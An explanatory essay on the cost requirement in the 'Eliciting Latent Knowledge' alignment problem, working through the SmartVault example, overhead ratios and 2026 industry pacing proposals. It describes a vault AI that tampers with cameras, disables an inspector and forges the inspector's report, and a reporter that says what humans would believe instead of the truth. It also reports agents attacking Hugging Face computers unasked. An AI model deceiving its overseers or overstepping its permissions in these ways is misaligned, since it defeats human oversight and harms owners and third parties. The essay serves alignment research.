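# The cost requirement in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

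## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. A model that has learned to predict the world may hold information that never shows up in its predictions. The problem is how to train such a model to report that information honestly, including when no human could check the answer.

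*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its name and its usual form. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, and Ajeya Cotra joined them from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They described a series of training strategies and a way each might fail, but offered no solution. They also set out their rules for accepting or rejecting a strategy, one of which concerns cost.

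### The SmartVault

The working example is a fictional building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond and contains many sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators to stop a sophisticated thief, so the owner gives the job to an AI system.

That system is built around the predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera will record if the vault carries out those actions. Human evaluators watch predicted footage and judge how good the outcome looks, and another model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and executes the one whose predicted footage scores best. Because nobody has to understand the actions themselves, the design can protect the diamond better than its owner could.

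The evaluators judge action sequences by predicted footage, which can mislead them. Some sequences keep the diamond on its pedestal, while others let it be taken but leave a convincing fake behind or tamper with the camera so that it goes on showing a diamond. If the predicted footage looks the same, the search doesn't favour the sequences that keep the diamond. It may even favour those that lose it, because, as Christiano points out in an earlier essay, *My research methodology*, a scene staged for the camera can look much better than any future that is actually achievable.

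More cameras, cameras that watch each other, or a human inspector would help. Christiano and colleagues think such precautions are sensible but don't rely on them, because a capable enough planner might defeat any given set of sensors. In the case that worries them most, the vault incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspector's report itself. They would also rather avoid a world where powerful systems search for ways to fool their owners and only the latest hardware prevents them from succeeding.

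Their alternative starts from the observation that the predictor already contains the missing fact. Suppose it correctly forecasts that a camera will show a diamond after a thief has tampered with the camera. It could hardly do this unless something in its computation represented the tampering. People understand what it means for a camera not to show what is in the room. If the evaluators could ask the predictor whether this will happen and get a truthful answer, they could discard every plan that involves tampering without understanding how the tampering worked.

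### Two reporters that fit the same training data

Neural networks often have several "heads", final stages that turn one shared internal computation into different kinds of output. The predictor has a head that produces video. Christiano and colleagues add a second head, the reporter, so that the developer can ask the predictor questions. The reporter reads the same internal state and answers in natural language.

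Human labellers would often get the most important cases wrong, so the baseline strategy trains the reporter only on cases where people can be confident of the answer. The developer lets a weak AI operate the actuators, so that the labellers can follow everything that happens. The weak AI may try to tamper with the camera, but only in ways that any viewer would spot. The hope is that a reporter trained to answer these easy questions correctly will still do so when the plans become too complicated for people to follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has to work out the situation anyway, and translating what it has worked out would be the natural way to answer a question.

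Whether the hope holds depends on what goes on inside the predictor, and nobody can describe that for a model that does not exist yet. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" therefore makes a simplifying assumption and models both the predictor and the human as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first, and probabilities specify how. Reasoning in such a network means fixing the observed variables and computing the probabilities of the others' possible values. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the action sequence, and infers the rest, including the second part of the video. A human labeller sees both parts of the video and the actions, and infers the rest in the human network.

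The two networks may have different variables. For example, the human network might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. Translating between them is easy in this instance, because one can find the point that holds the diamond, check which of the human options covers it, and set the human variable accordingly. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the publication, *ARC's first technical report*, describes learning this kind of mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

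The developer wants the direct translator, a reporter that does this for every human concept. But another reporter, the human simulator, would also pass the training. It takes from the predictor only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part, and then works out what a human would conclude from seeing them.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the training data. Both answer that the diamond is there when it stays put, and that it is gone when a thief takes it in full view. Their answers differ when a plan removes the diamond and leaves no sign that a human would notice. The direct translator then answers "no", because the predictor represents the diamond as gone, while the human simulator answers "yes", because a human watching the video would still see a diamond.

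Christiano wrote the same contrast in symbols in another earlier essay, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let *S* be the set of possible histories of the world as the human conceives them, *P* the human's prior probabilities over those histories, and *O* the function that gives the observations each history would produce. The AI has its own versions, *S′*, *P′* and *O′*. Let *c* be the correspondence that takes a history in the AI's terms to the same history in human terms, and let *Answer* be the ordinary meaning of a question once one knows the probabilities in human terms. For a question *q* and observations *ω*, the two policies are:

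- IntendedAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, *c*(*P′*(*s′* | *O′*(*s′*) = *ω*)))
- HumanAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *ω*))

IntendedAnswer draws its inferences in the AI's model and then translates the result using the correspondence *c*, while HumanAnswer draws its inferences in the human's model, directly from the observations. In Christiano's example, one history has a cat in the room, and in another somebody has hacked the camera to show a cat. The correspondence *c* distinguishes these histories, but HumanAnswer treats them alike because both produce the same video, from which the human concludes that there is a cat. The formulas also suggest why training might produce the wrong policy. HumanAnswer needs only the human's model, while IntendedAnswer needs *c*, which could be very complicated, so a training process that favours simple solutions might favour HumanAnswer.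 Christiano called this argument shaky, but good enough to take the problem seriously.

For the baseline strategy, even that is unnecessary. Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, which measures how far its answers differ from the labels. When the labels are all correct, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss, so the data don't favour either one. Any mistakes in the labels give the human simulator a lower loss, because it reproduces them and the direct translator does not. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside because they consider the problem hard enough without them.

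The two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, have stayed in use longer than most of the strategies built around them. In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it no longer pursued most of the 2021 approaches. Its later work, described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, tries to use a network's weights to estimate how often the network will misbehave. But *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on teaching language models to behave as though under better oversight, still uses the two reporters to explain the gap between what a model represents and what it outputs.

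### Builder and breaker

The argument against the baseline strategy was one round of a game that ARC uses as its research method. One player, the builder, proposes ways to train an honest reporter, and the other, the breaker, tries to describe a case in which the proposal fails. (The same person can play both parts.) With the baseline as the example, a round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy: train on questions that people can answer with confidence.
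2. The breaker proposes a test case: the predictor and the humans reason with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that case, the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, the human simulator.
5. The builder may contest the case, by demanding more detail and looking for an inconsistency in it, or by arguing that training would find the good reporter after all.

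If the builder's objection succeeds, the breaker has to find another case; otherwise, the builder has to find another strategy. Neither side writes out every detail, but either can ask the other to be more precise. A counterexample does not count if it stops working when someone fills in the details.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a case he constructed against one of his own proposals, in which an AI predicts everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms. The case turned out to be impossible, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world, so the simulation would have to contain itself in full detail. But the same difficulty arose when he assumed only that the AI's model works at a lower level than the human one, or is simply alien to it, and he could not rule out that version.

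To win a round, the breaker has to show, among other things, that the trained model understands the question and that its answer is unambiguously wrong. The model counts as understanding the question if it can predict how humans would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. Swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it is plainly theft, but Christiano and colleagues would not rest a counterexample on someone replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years, because it is less clear what to call that. They call the resulting problem "narrow" ELK, since it leaves out borderline cases and concepts that humans lack.

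The last condition is that the model knows better. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives no formal definition of knowledge and says not to expect one before the problem is solved. It relies instead on a set of signs, the clearest of which is that a model correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while denying that the event took place. More generally, the paper looks for a feature of the model's computation that reliably correlates with the fact and lowers the model's loss because of that correlation. A SmartVault that predicts a diamond on camera *because* it is about to install a replica easily meets this test. Where the signs are mixed, human judgment decides. That would be a serious weakness if the disputed cases were close, but the paper argues that the strategies proposed so far fail in cases where nobody would hesitate to say that the model knew.

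### Why one possible case is enough

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real neural network does only inference in a Bayes net. They expect a trained model to mix shortcuts, correlations, deduction and methods that nobody has thought of yet. They still count this case against a strategy because it breaks no law of logic or physics, and the strategy must not fail if a predictor happens to work this way, "regardless of how likely that is". In a comment on his own essay, Christiano wrote that he treats a story of failure as plausible until someone proves it implausible, which he admits is a low bar.

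"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that the simple case, in which the predictor does inference in a Bayes net, is informative about the messy one. A realistic predictor would probably still do something like that inference in some of its reasoning, alongside much else, so a method that fails in the simple case is unlikely to work in the messy one. The report allows that the mess could delay the failure until models are larger. As a caricature, a method that works on clean networks of up to a billion parameters might work on realistic ones of up to a trillion.

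The main reason for the standard is the concern that a method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could stop working soon after they become able to, with little warning and little time to devise a replacement. A method that works whatever the model has learned would avoid that risk. The standard also speeds up research, because a single hypothetical counterexample is enough to reject an idea that might have taken months to build and test.

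The Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its website that this approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure real models turn out to have. A lost round shows that a strategy comes without a guarantee, but not how often it would fail, or whether it would ever fail on a model that somebody actually builds. For example, Christiano and colleagues report that some optimists expect the baseline strategy, training on easy questions, to simply work in practice. The mere possibility of a human simulator does not prove them wrong.

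It is also not obvious that any strategy could pass. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%. He and his co-authors would also count it as progress to find a test case that defeats every strategy they can think of and makes them doubt that the problem can be solved.

A proposal can also fail because it requires too much computation, even if it never produces a dishonest answer. In *My research methodology*, Christiano rejects an algorithm if he can tell a story in which it is "uncompetitive" or one in which the AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. Christiano and colleagues apply the same rule to ELK by requiring that a solution use only a little more computation than training the system with no safeguard. In some rounds of the game, the breaker wins because the proposal exceeds this limit.

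## What the report requires of the cost

### The unaligned benchmark

Calling a safeguard cheap or expensive requires a system without the safeguard to compare it with. Christiano and colleagues call that system the unaligned benchmark. In the formal problem statement, an appendix to their report, they define it by three things:

- an architecture, *M*, which is the layout of a model together with the parameters that training can adjust;
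- a loss function, *L*(*M*), which is lower the better the model does its task;
- an optimization algorithm, which looks for parameters that make the loss small.

None of these involves honesty. The benchmark is the model a developer would train if they cared only about the task. That task might be predicting video, predicting how people would label images, or earning reward by acting in a real environment, so the definition applies well beyond the SmartVault.

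In the SmartVault, the benchmark is the predictor, which another appendix sketches in code. It is a variational autoencoder, a kind of network that describes each observation by a list of numbers from which it can roughly reconstruct the observation. One part takes the early footage and the actions, and predicts the numbers that will describe what happens. A second part also takes the later footage, and infers the numbers that describe what did happen. A third part turns the numbers back into footage. The loss rises when the prediction differs from the second part's description, and when the reconstructed footage poorly matches the real footage. Stochastic gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to lower the loss on a few examples. All of this comes before anyone adds a reporter, and a solution's extra cost is whatever it requires beyond the predictor and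 its training.

### Three demands besides honesty

To turn the benchmark into a solution, the developer supplies a modified architecture, *M⁺*. It has the same inputs and outputs as *M*, except that after producing all its other outputs it can answer a question in natural language. The developer also supplies a modified way of training it. One option is to train *M⁺* from scratch on a new loss. Another is to train *M* in the usual way and then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training with a different loss. Christiano and colleagues leave that choice open, but apart from honest answers they demand three things:

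1. **Training:** the modified training procedure must use "a similar amount of computation".
2. **Running time:** the trained model must run in similar time to the trained benchmark.
3. **Performance:** when nobody asks the model a question, its loss must be similar to the benchmark's.

A proposal can meet one of these requirements and fail another. The developer trains the model once but runs it every time somebody uses it. The SmartVault's search may try a huge number of action sequences, and the owner would want to ask about tampering in each. If an answer takes as long as a prediction, the search can try only half as many sequences in the same time, even if the reporter took little compute to train.

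Without the performance requirement, a developer could keep both costs down by training a cruder predictor that people can easily understand. Such a system might be honest, but it would protect the diamond less well. One can express that shortfall as a cost. If a modified system takes 10^26 operations to train but predicts only as well as an ordinary system that took 10^25, it has used ten times as much computation for the same performance.

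The performance requirement applies only when nobody asks a question, but the limit on running time has no such exception, so if we read it literally, it includes the time spent answering questions.

Extra training time can also become extra running time, because a predictor might keep learning while it runs. For example, once it has worked out what objects a scene contains, it might train a small specialized model to simulate them faster. That model could hold knowledge of its own, and eliciting it might require solving a small version of ELK for every input. Christiano and colleagues admit that this may sound like a lot, but they answer in a footnote that the additional work won't slow the predictor down much if ELK is competitive, which they explain as "if learning the reporter doesn't take much extra time beyond learning the predictor".

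Their answer depends on how much longer inner learning takes when it includes training an inner reporter. If the predictor spends half its running time on inner learning, and training the reporter adds 10% to that half, the whole system runs 5% slower. If the reporter made inner learning take a thousand times as long, the system would run about 500 times slower. A method that needs a lot of computation for training would then break the limit on running time as well.

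### "A small amount more"

The problem statement gives no number for "similar". In the main text, Christiano and colleagues are a little more definite, calling a solution "competitive" if it uses "only a small amount more computation than training the unaligned benchmark". Their reason, as the word "competitive" suggests, is that developers might not use a safeguard that puts them far behind those who do without it.

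A footnote adds that the amount should ideally scale "sublinearly" with the cost of the benchmark, meaning more slowly than that cost grows. This must refer to the extra computation, because the total for a solution that includes training the predictor can't grow more slowly than the cost of training the predictor.

One proposal that fails uses AI assistants to teach humans everything the predictor knows. The objection is that training such assistants might take "much more total computation" than training the SmartVault AI. Christiano and colleagues therefore accept a little extra computation but not a lot, and they don't say how much is too much.

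ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for new strategies, gives the developer "a limited computational budget" for training the AI assistants. Their training therefore counts towards the total, even though the assistants are not part of the final product. ARC expects that people could eventually understand what the predictor knows, given enough time or AI assistance. The hard case is when they can't do so with "similar computational resources" to those that gradient descent used.

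In the comments under the announcement, someone asked why it was acceptable to push training away from a human simulator and towards a costlier honest reporter, if it was not acceptable to push the predictor towards concepts that humans share. Another commenter replied that training the reporter would hopefully cost little compared with training the predictor, "maybe like 10% or something". Doubling the reporter's cost would then raise it from 10% to 20% of the predictor's. The commenter considered that tolerable, but thought that interfering with the predictor's training could do far more damage.

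The commenter was probably Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report with two others. The writer of a later reply in the same exchange agrees with "Ajeya and Mark", apparently referring to two earlier answers, the second of which is the comment with the percentage.

The 10% is a rough hope about what a reporter would cost, not a limit, and the comment applies it specifically to the human simulator. It doesn't cover how much more an honest reporter would cost. If an honest reporter took twice as much training as the human simulator, the total training cost would rise from 110% of the benchmark's to 120%. If it took ten times as much, training the reporter would cost as much as training the predictor.

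### The overhead ratio

It helps to replace these phrases with a single quantity. Let *C* be the computation needed to train the unaligned benchmark, and let *E* be the extra training computation that a solution needs. The overhead ratio is

*r* = *E* / *C*,

and the total bill is (1 + *r*) × *C*. When the developer fine-tunes an existing predictor, *E* is the cost of the fine-tuning and of anything else it requires, such as AI assistants. When the developer trains the modified system from scratch, there is no separate bill for the reporter, and *E* is the total minus *C*.

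Take a predictor that needs 10^26 operations:

- With *r* = 0.1, the solution needs 10^25 extra operations, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26.
- With *r* = 1, it needs another 10^26, for a total of 2 × 10^26.
- With *r* = 1000, it needs 10^29 extra operations, which makes the predictor's own cost a rounding error.

Every wording of the requirement allows an overhead of 0.1 and rules out an overhead of 1000. An overhead of *r* = 1, which doubles the cost, is harder to place. Few people would call double the cost "a small amount more", so the main text seems to require *r* well below 1. "Similar" is looser, since someone used to comparing training runs that differ by many powers of ten might well call two runs similar if one cost twice as much as the other.

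The strategies that Christiano and colleagues consider don't settle the matter. One of them penalizes a reporter if it would work with many different predictors, since a human simulator needs only the predicted footage. Computing this penalty involves searching for a simpler predictor that is still consistent with the reporter. A new search at every training step would take a huge amount of computation, so they suggest training one alternative predictor alongside the real one and reusing it from step to step. Training this second predictor would probably put *r* near 1. They reject the strategy because a dishonest reporter could get around the penalty, and they don't object to the added computation. Perhaps they would accept a doubling, or perhaps they saw no point in estimating the computation carefully when the strategy failed anyway.

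The report proposes imitative generalization, in which a machine searches for the change to human beliefs that lets humans predict the data best. It allows the search as much computation as training the benchmark would have taken. The value of *r* is again unclear, because it could be close to 0 if the search replaces the training of the predictor, but is about 1 if the developer has to do both.

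"Cost parity" would therefore be a poor name for the requirement. It could mean that the whole solution costs the same as the benchmark (*r* = 0) or that the reporter costs the same as the predictor (*r* = 1). The phrase is a later label and appears in neither the ELK report nor the prize announcement.

### How the extra cost grows

A value of *r* describes a single training run. Christiano and colleagues want strategies that keep working however far developers scale up their models, so it also matters what happens to *r* as *C* grows. There are four broad possibilities:

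- A **fixed** cost stays the same whatever the size of the benchmark, so *r* falls in proportion as *C* rises.
- A **proportional** cost grows at the same rate as *C*, so *r* stays constant.
- A **sublinear** cost grows more slowly than *C*, so *r* falls. (A fixed cost is the extreme case.)
- A **superlinear** cost grows faster than *C*, so *r* rises without limit.

The table gives the overhead ratio for some invented examples at three sizes of benchmark.

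| Extra computation, *E* | Kind of growth | *r* at *C* = 10^26 | *r* at *C* = 10^28 | *r* at *C* = 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | fixed | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 × *C* | proportional | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *C* | proportional | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1000 × *C* | proportional | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| *C*^0.9 | sublinear | 0.0025 | 0.0016 | 0.001 |
| 10^-14 × *C*^1.5 | superlinear | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

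For the sublinear example, the extra cost at *C* = 10^26 is 10^23.4, or about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, which is 0.25% of the benchmark's cost. The ratio of the extra cost to the benchmark's cost is *C*^0.9 / *C* = *C*^-0.1, so each tenfold increase in *C* lowers it by about a fifth.

Three of the examples have the same overhead, 10%, when *C* is 10^26, so a developer who tested them only at that size could not tell them apart. At 10^28, the fixed overhead is negligible, while the superlinear one doubles the total. This is a reason to be careful with any single measurement of a reporter's overhead, even a low one.

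Sublinear growth doesn't guarantee a small extra cost either. If the extra cost were 1000 × *C*^0.9, it would be about 2.5 times the benchmark's cost at *C* = 10^26 and would not fall to 10% of it until *C* reached 10^40. Conversely, an extra cost that is always 10% of the benchmark's is small by most standards but not sublinear. The main text's requirement, which concerns the size of the extra cost, is therefore different from the footnote's, which concerns its growth. Only the size requirement is firm, because the footnote's is qualified with "ideally".

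Even an overhead of 1000 need not be permanent. If it came from a fixed cost of 10^29 operations and a benchmark of 10^26, it would drop to 10 for a benchmark of 10^28 and to 0.1 for a benchmark of 10^30. But a developer whose benchmark takes 10^26 operations would still need a thousand times the planned computation before getting any benefit.

### Human labour

The problem statement limits computation, running time and loss, but not the human labour that training a reporter would also require. In the code that Christiano and colleagues sketch, a human asks a question about each example and judges the reporter's answer. This human work does not count towards *r*, unlike the work that the computer does in between.

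Christiano and colleagues suspect that the reporter may need a lot of labelled data, because the hardest cases for ELK are those where an honest reporter is complex compared with the predictor. The labels also have to be very accurate, because mistakes favour the human simulator. Their figures range from 10,000 examples, for a reporter that learns efficiently, to a billion examples with no errors. If labelling an example took one minute, 10,000 examples would take one person about a month, and a billion would take more than 8,000 people a full working year.

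The report says that being extremely careful when labelling every example "may increase costs unacceptably", and it suggests ways to be careful only where it matters. One is to use an algorithm to find the few examples that most influence the reporter, then check those again or discard them. Another is to train an AI critic to point out how a human judgment might be wrong, so that the human can decline to judge when in doubt. Both replace some human labour with computation, which also counts towards the cost.

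If a predictor keeps learning while it works, the reporter has to replace human labelling with extra running time, because nobody can call in human labellers each time the predictor trains an inner model. Christiano and colleagues note that the reporter would instead have to learn the relevant facts about humans and use them in place of human labour.

The problem statement doesn't limit the calendar time people spend thinking either. Christiano and colleagues imagine people studying a predictor whose workings are alien to them, and taking "a mere few years" to recognise which parts of it correspond to familiar things. They don't expect anyone to have time for this, but they hope that describing a procedure that would succeed given the time will lead them to a loss function that could train a reporter much sooner. A method that really needed those years could still meet all three demands.

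## Why a large multiple of the training cost counts as failure

A reporter that took a thousand times as much computation to train as its predictor would count as a failure in ARC's game between builder and breaker, even if it answered every question honestly, because other developers could skip the extra computation and build the predictor alone.

The SmartVault's owner could avoid the problem by refusing to build a system that picks plans by their predicted results even when people can't understand the plans. Christiano and colleagues worry that this method might work very well, which could create "strong incentives for someone to build such AI systems". Someone may then deploy them despite significant risks and everyone else's best efforts to prevent it.

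They make this point about not building such systems at all, but a safeguard that requires far more compute has much the same effect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 operations. A safeguarded version that took a thousand times as much compute would need 5 × 10^29. Nobody can run that today, so a developer who insisted on the safeguard would have to do without a system of that size.

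Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Powerful systems whose workings and plans people cannot follow may turn out to be very useful.
2. If they do, someone will have an incentive to build one without a safeguard.
3. A safeguard that multiplies the cost leaves that incentive in place.
4. Nobody can rely on developers and governments to coordinate so that no one acts on it.
5. So a costly safeguard does not remove the danger, even if it works perfectly.

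The SmartVault passage supplies steps 1, 2 and 4. Step 3 is what the demand for a "competitive" solution adds.

### The benchmark as a rival

Christiano had already made a version of this argument in his 2018 essay *An unaligned benchmark*. He argued that alignment researchers have to compete with AI systems that might be unaligned. He warned that the further the researchers' methods fall short of those systems, the more pressure everyone will feel to give up on aligned AI and accept the risk.

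Put that way, cost is a matter of degree. A 10% overhead creates a little pressure to abandon a method and a tenfold cost creates more, but no particular figure makes the method useless. The ELK report instead treats cost as a condition that a proposal either meets or fails. This suits a game in which somebody has to win each round, but it requires a stronger argument. The pressure has to become decisive somewhere between a small overhead and a large one, and the five steps by themselves don't show where.

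### Whether anyone would build the unsafe version

Christiano illustrates the first step with an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse everything they don't understand. If they always refuse, they permanently give up many things their AI could do.

That might not be much of a loss, because the best plans that people can understand may be nearly as good as the best plans overall. The diamond's owner could then buy thicker doors and a better alarm instead of using an opaque planner. Christiano and colleagues don't have to deny this, since they claim only that opaque planning *may* turn out to be very effective. If it doesn't, the problem of eliciting latent knowledge matters less, and so does the training cost of solving it. Their conclusion is therefore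 conditional too. A thousandfold overhead is a failure if systems that nobody understands are much better than the alternatives.

There is some evidence that we live in such a world. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues could recognise only some of the computation inside large language models, and they thought models might become harder to understand as they passed human ability. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that by September 2026 AI had become good enough at building the next generation of AI to speed up progress drastically. So developers gain a lot from systems they only partly understand. But these systems don't search through predicted video as the SmartVault does, and their success doesn't show that plans nobody can follow work better than plans people can follow.

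The second step, about the incentive, is stronger than it looks. A reader might object that self-interest alone should make developers pay for an honest reporter. The owner of the SmartVault wants a diamond and has no use for footage of one, so a vault that might swap the diamond for a fake is a bad product.

It would if they could see the failures, but without a reporter, the person deciding whether to pay can't tell the two kinds of vault apart. The savings are immediate, while the loss may never be discovered and may fall on other people. Amodei himself writes that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks of AI more acute.

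The step also needs only one developer to act on the incentive, which is more likely the more developers there are who could. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If there were two hundred such developers, at least one would almost certainly act on the incentive, but with only two, it is possible that neither would.

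### What an expensive safeguard does to the incentive

Companies in other industries pay for expensive safety measures, sometimes because the law requires them and sometimes because they help sales. Amodei (2026) thinks the commercial incentive already works in AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each recruit to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and adds that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

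If safety attracts staff and customers, a developer might profit from a safeguard that costs more than it saves. This is a serious objection to the third step, but it probably doesn't apply to large multiples of the training cost. Amodei is describing his own company and gives no costs for the practices that spread this way. He also says the effect is stronger for a company in the lead, but a company that pays ten times as much as its rivals for the same performance will not stay in the lead for long. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company racing for the lead to set a good example also induces others to race.

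Legal liability could also help by making developers pay for the harm they cause through carelessness. Both men want to keep it, but neither thinks it is enough. Mowshowitz's reason, which relates to the third step, is that liability doesn't align the incentives.

To see how large the remaining incentive is, it helps to turn computation into time. Suppose that the computation available for the largest training runs grows by a factor of *g* each year, and that it grows equally fast for everyone. Let *k* be the total cost of the safeguarded system as a multiple of the benchmark's, so that *k* = 1 + *r*. A developer who could train the benchmark today has to wait until the available computation is *k* times as large before training the safeguarded version. That takes *t* years, where *g*^*t* = *k*, so

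*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a growth rate of 5 times a year (90% confidence interval 4 to 6) for frontier language models since 2020, which means a doubling every 5.2 months. The table shows the delay for these rates and some lower ones.

| Growth per year, *g* | What the rate represents | *k* = 1.1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | top of the interval | 19 days | 0.4 years | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
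| 5 | central estimate | 22 days | 0.4 years | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 4 | bottom of the interval | 25 days | 0.5 years | 1.7 years | 5.0 years |
| 3 | training runs stop getting longer | 32 days | 0.6 years | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 2.5 | growth in the computing power of new chips | 38 days | 0.8 years | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 1.49 | a developer with a fixed budget | 87 days | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | 17 years |

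The table includes lower rates because growth may slow. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, about a third of the growth since 2020 came from longer training runs, and runs much longer than a year seem unlikely. Without that third, *g* would be about 3. The last row is for a developer whose spending stays flat and who benefits only from improvements in chip performance per dollar, which has risen by 49% a year since 2023.

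At the central estimate, a 10% overhead sets a developer back three weeks, a delay that a bug in the training code could also cause. Doubling the training cost sets the developer back about five months. Multiplying it by 1000 means a delay of more than four years, and would cancel three of the four orders of magnitude by which frontier training has grown since 2020. Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030, so a delay of that length starting at the end of 2026 would extend beyond the period its forecast covers.

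The lag can also be measured as a gap in ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a scale for comparing models, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, cost factors of 2, 10 and 1000 put a developer about 6, 20 and 60 points behind. The entire rise from September 2024 to November 2026 is about 30 points.

The formula leaves out several things, and they don't all push the same way:

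- **Better algorithms.** These reduce the computation needed for a given performance, so the careful developer catches up sooner. If they cut it to a third each year (an invented figure), the combined growth would be 15-fold, and a factor of 1000 would cost 2.6 years.
- **Money.** A rich developer might pay for a doubling at once and not wait at all. Nobody could do that with a factor of 1000.
- **Running time.** The formula covers training only, not any time the reporter adds when the finished model runs.
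- **Changes in the overhead.** With a sublinear extra cost, the lag shrinks as models get larger.

The formula also does not account for what can happen during the lag. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Two months later, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. At *g* = 5, a lag of 6 to 12 months corresponds to a cost multiple of between 2.2 and 5. If he is right about the speed, even a fairly modest overhead could mean that the careful developer only has agents like those of July 2026 when the careless one has agents that can take over the internet.

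Still, the delay from a small overhead is short enough that law, reputation or a little patience could make up for it. The acceptable overhead therefore depends on how long developers are willing to wait for one another. If they can all hold back for *T* years, they can use a safeguard that multiplies the cost by *g*^*T*.

### How long developers will wait for one another

The fourth step of the argument is a political claim. When Christiano and colleagues made it in 2021, they were largely guessing what people would do once powerful AI was close. Some evidence emerged in the autumn of 2026.

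In September Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever others did.

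Alberto reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and that Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Amodei writes that by November evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the whole industry, and the United States had set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, with more than a hundred to follow.

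Anthropic also promised a waiting period, which Häggström quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

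These delays fit into the formula, with *k* = 5^*T*:

| Delay | Status at the end of 2026 | Equivalent cost multiple at *g* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | adopted by Anthropic as an experiment | 1.06 |
| 6 weeks | adopted by Anthropic for its next model | 1.2 |
| 60 to 90 days | proposed as law | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| 1 to 2 years | what Amodei hopes a slowdown might gain | 5 to 25 |
| 4.3 years | no proposal by Amodei | 1000 |

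The comparison overstates how much the waiting periods restrict a company, because they forbid only one use of a new model. But they repeat with each model. Häggström imagines six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, or a multiple of about 1.4. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to between 1 and 1.5 years, or a multiple of 5 to 11, if each wait delays the next model by its full length.

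So a leading company did give up some time without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and the heads of competing companies endorsed the idea within days. These facts support the objection that the fourth step is too pessimistic. They suggest that overheads of 10% or 20% would not deter every developer, even without a law.

The case for pessimism is stronger for large multiples. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. Support within the industry also had limits. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies might keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping a model in-house would not help much with the SmartVault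 problem, because the first person the SmartVault deceives is its owner.

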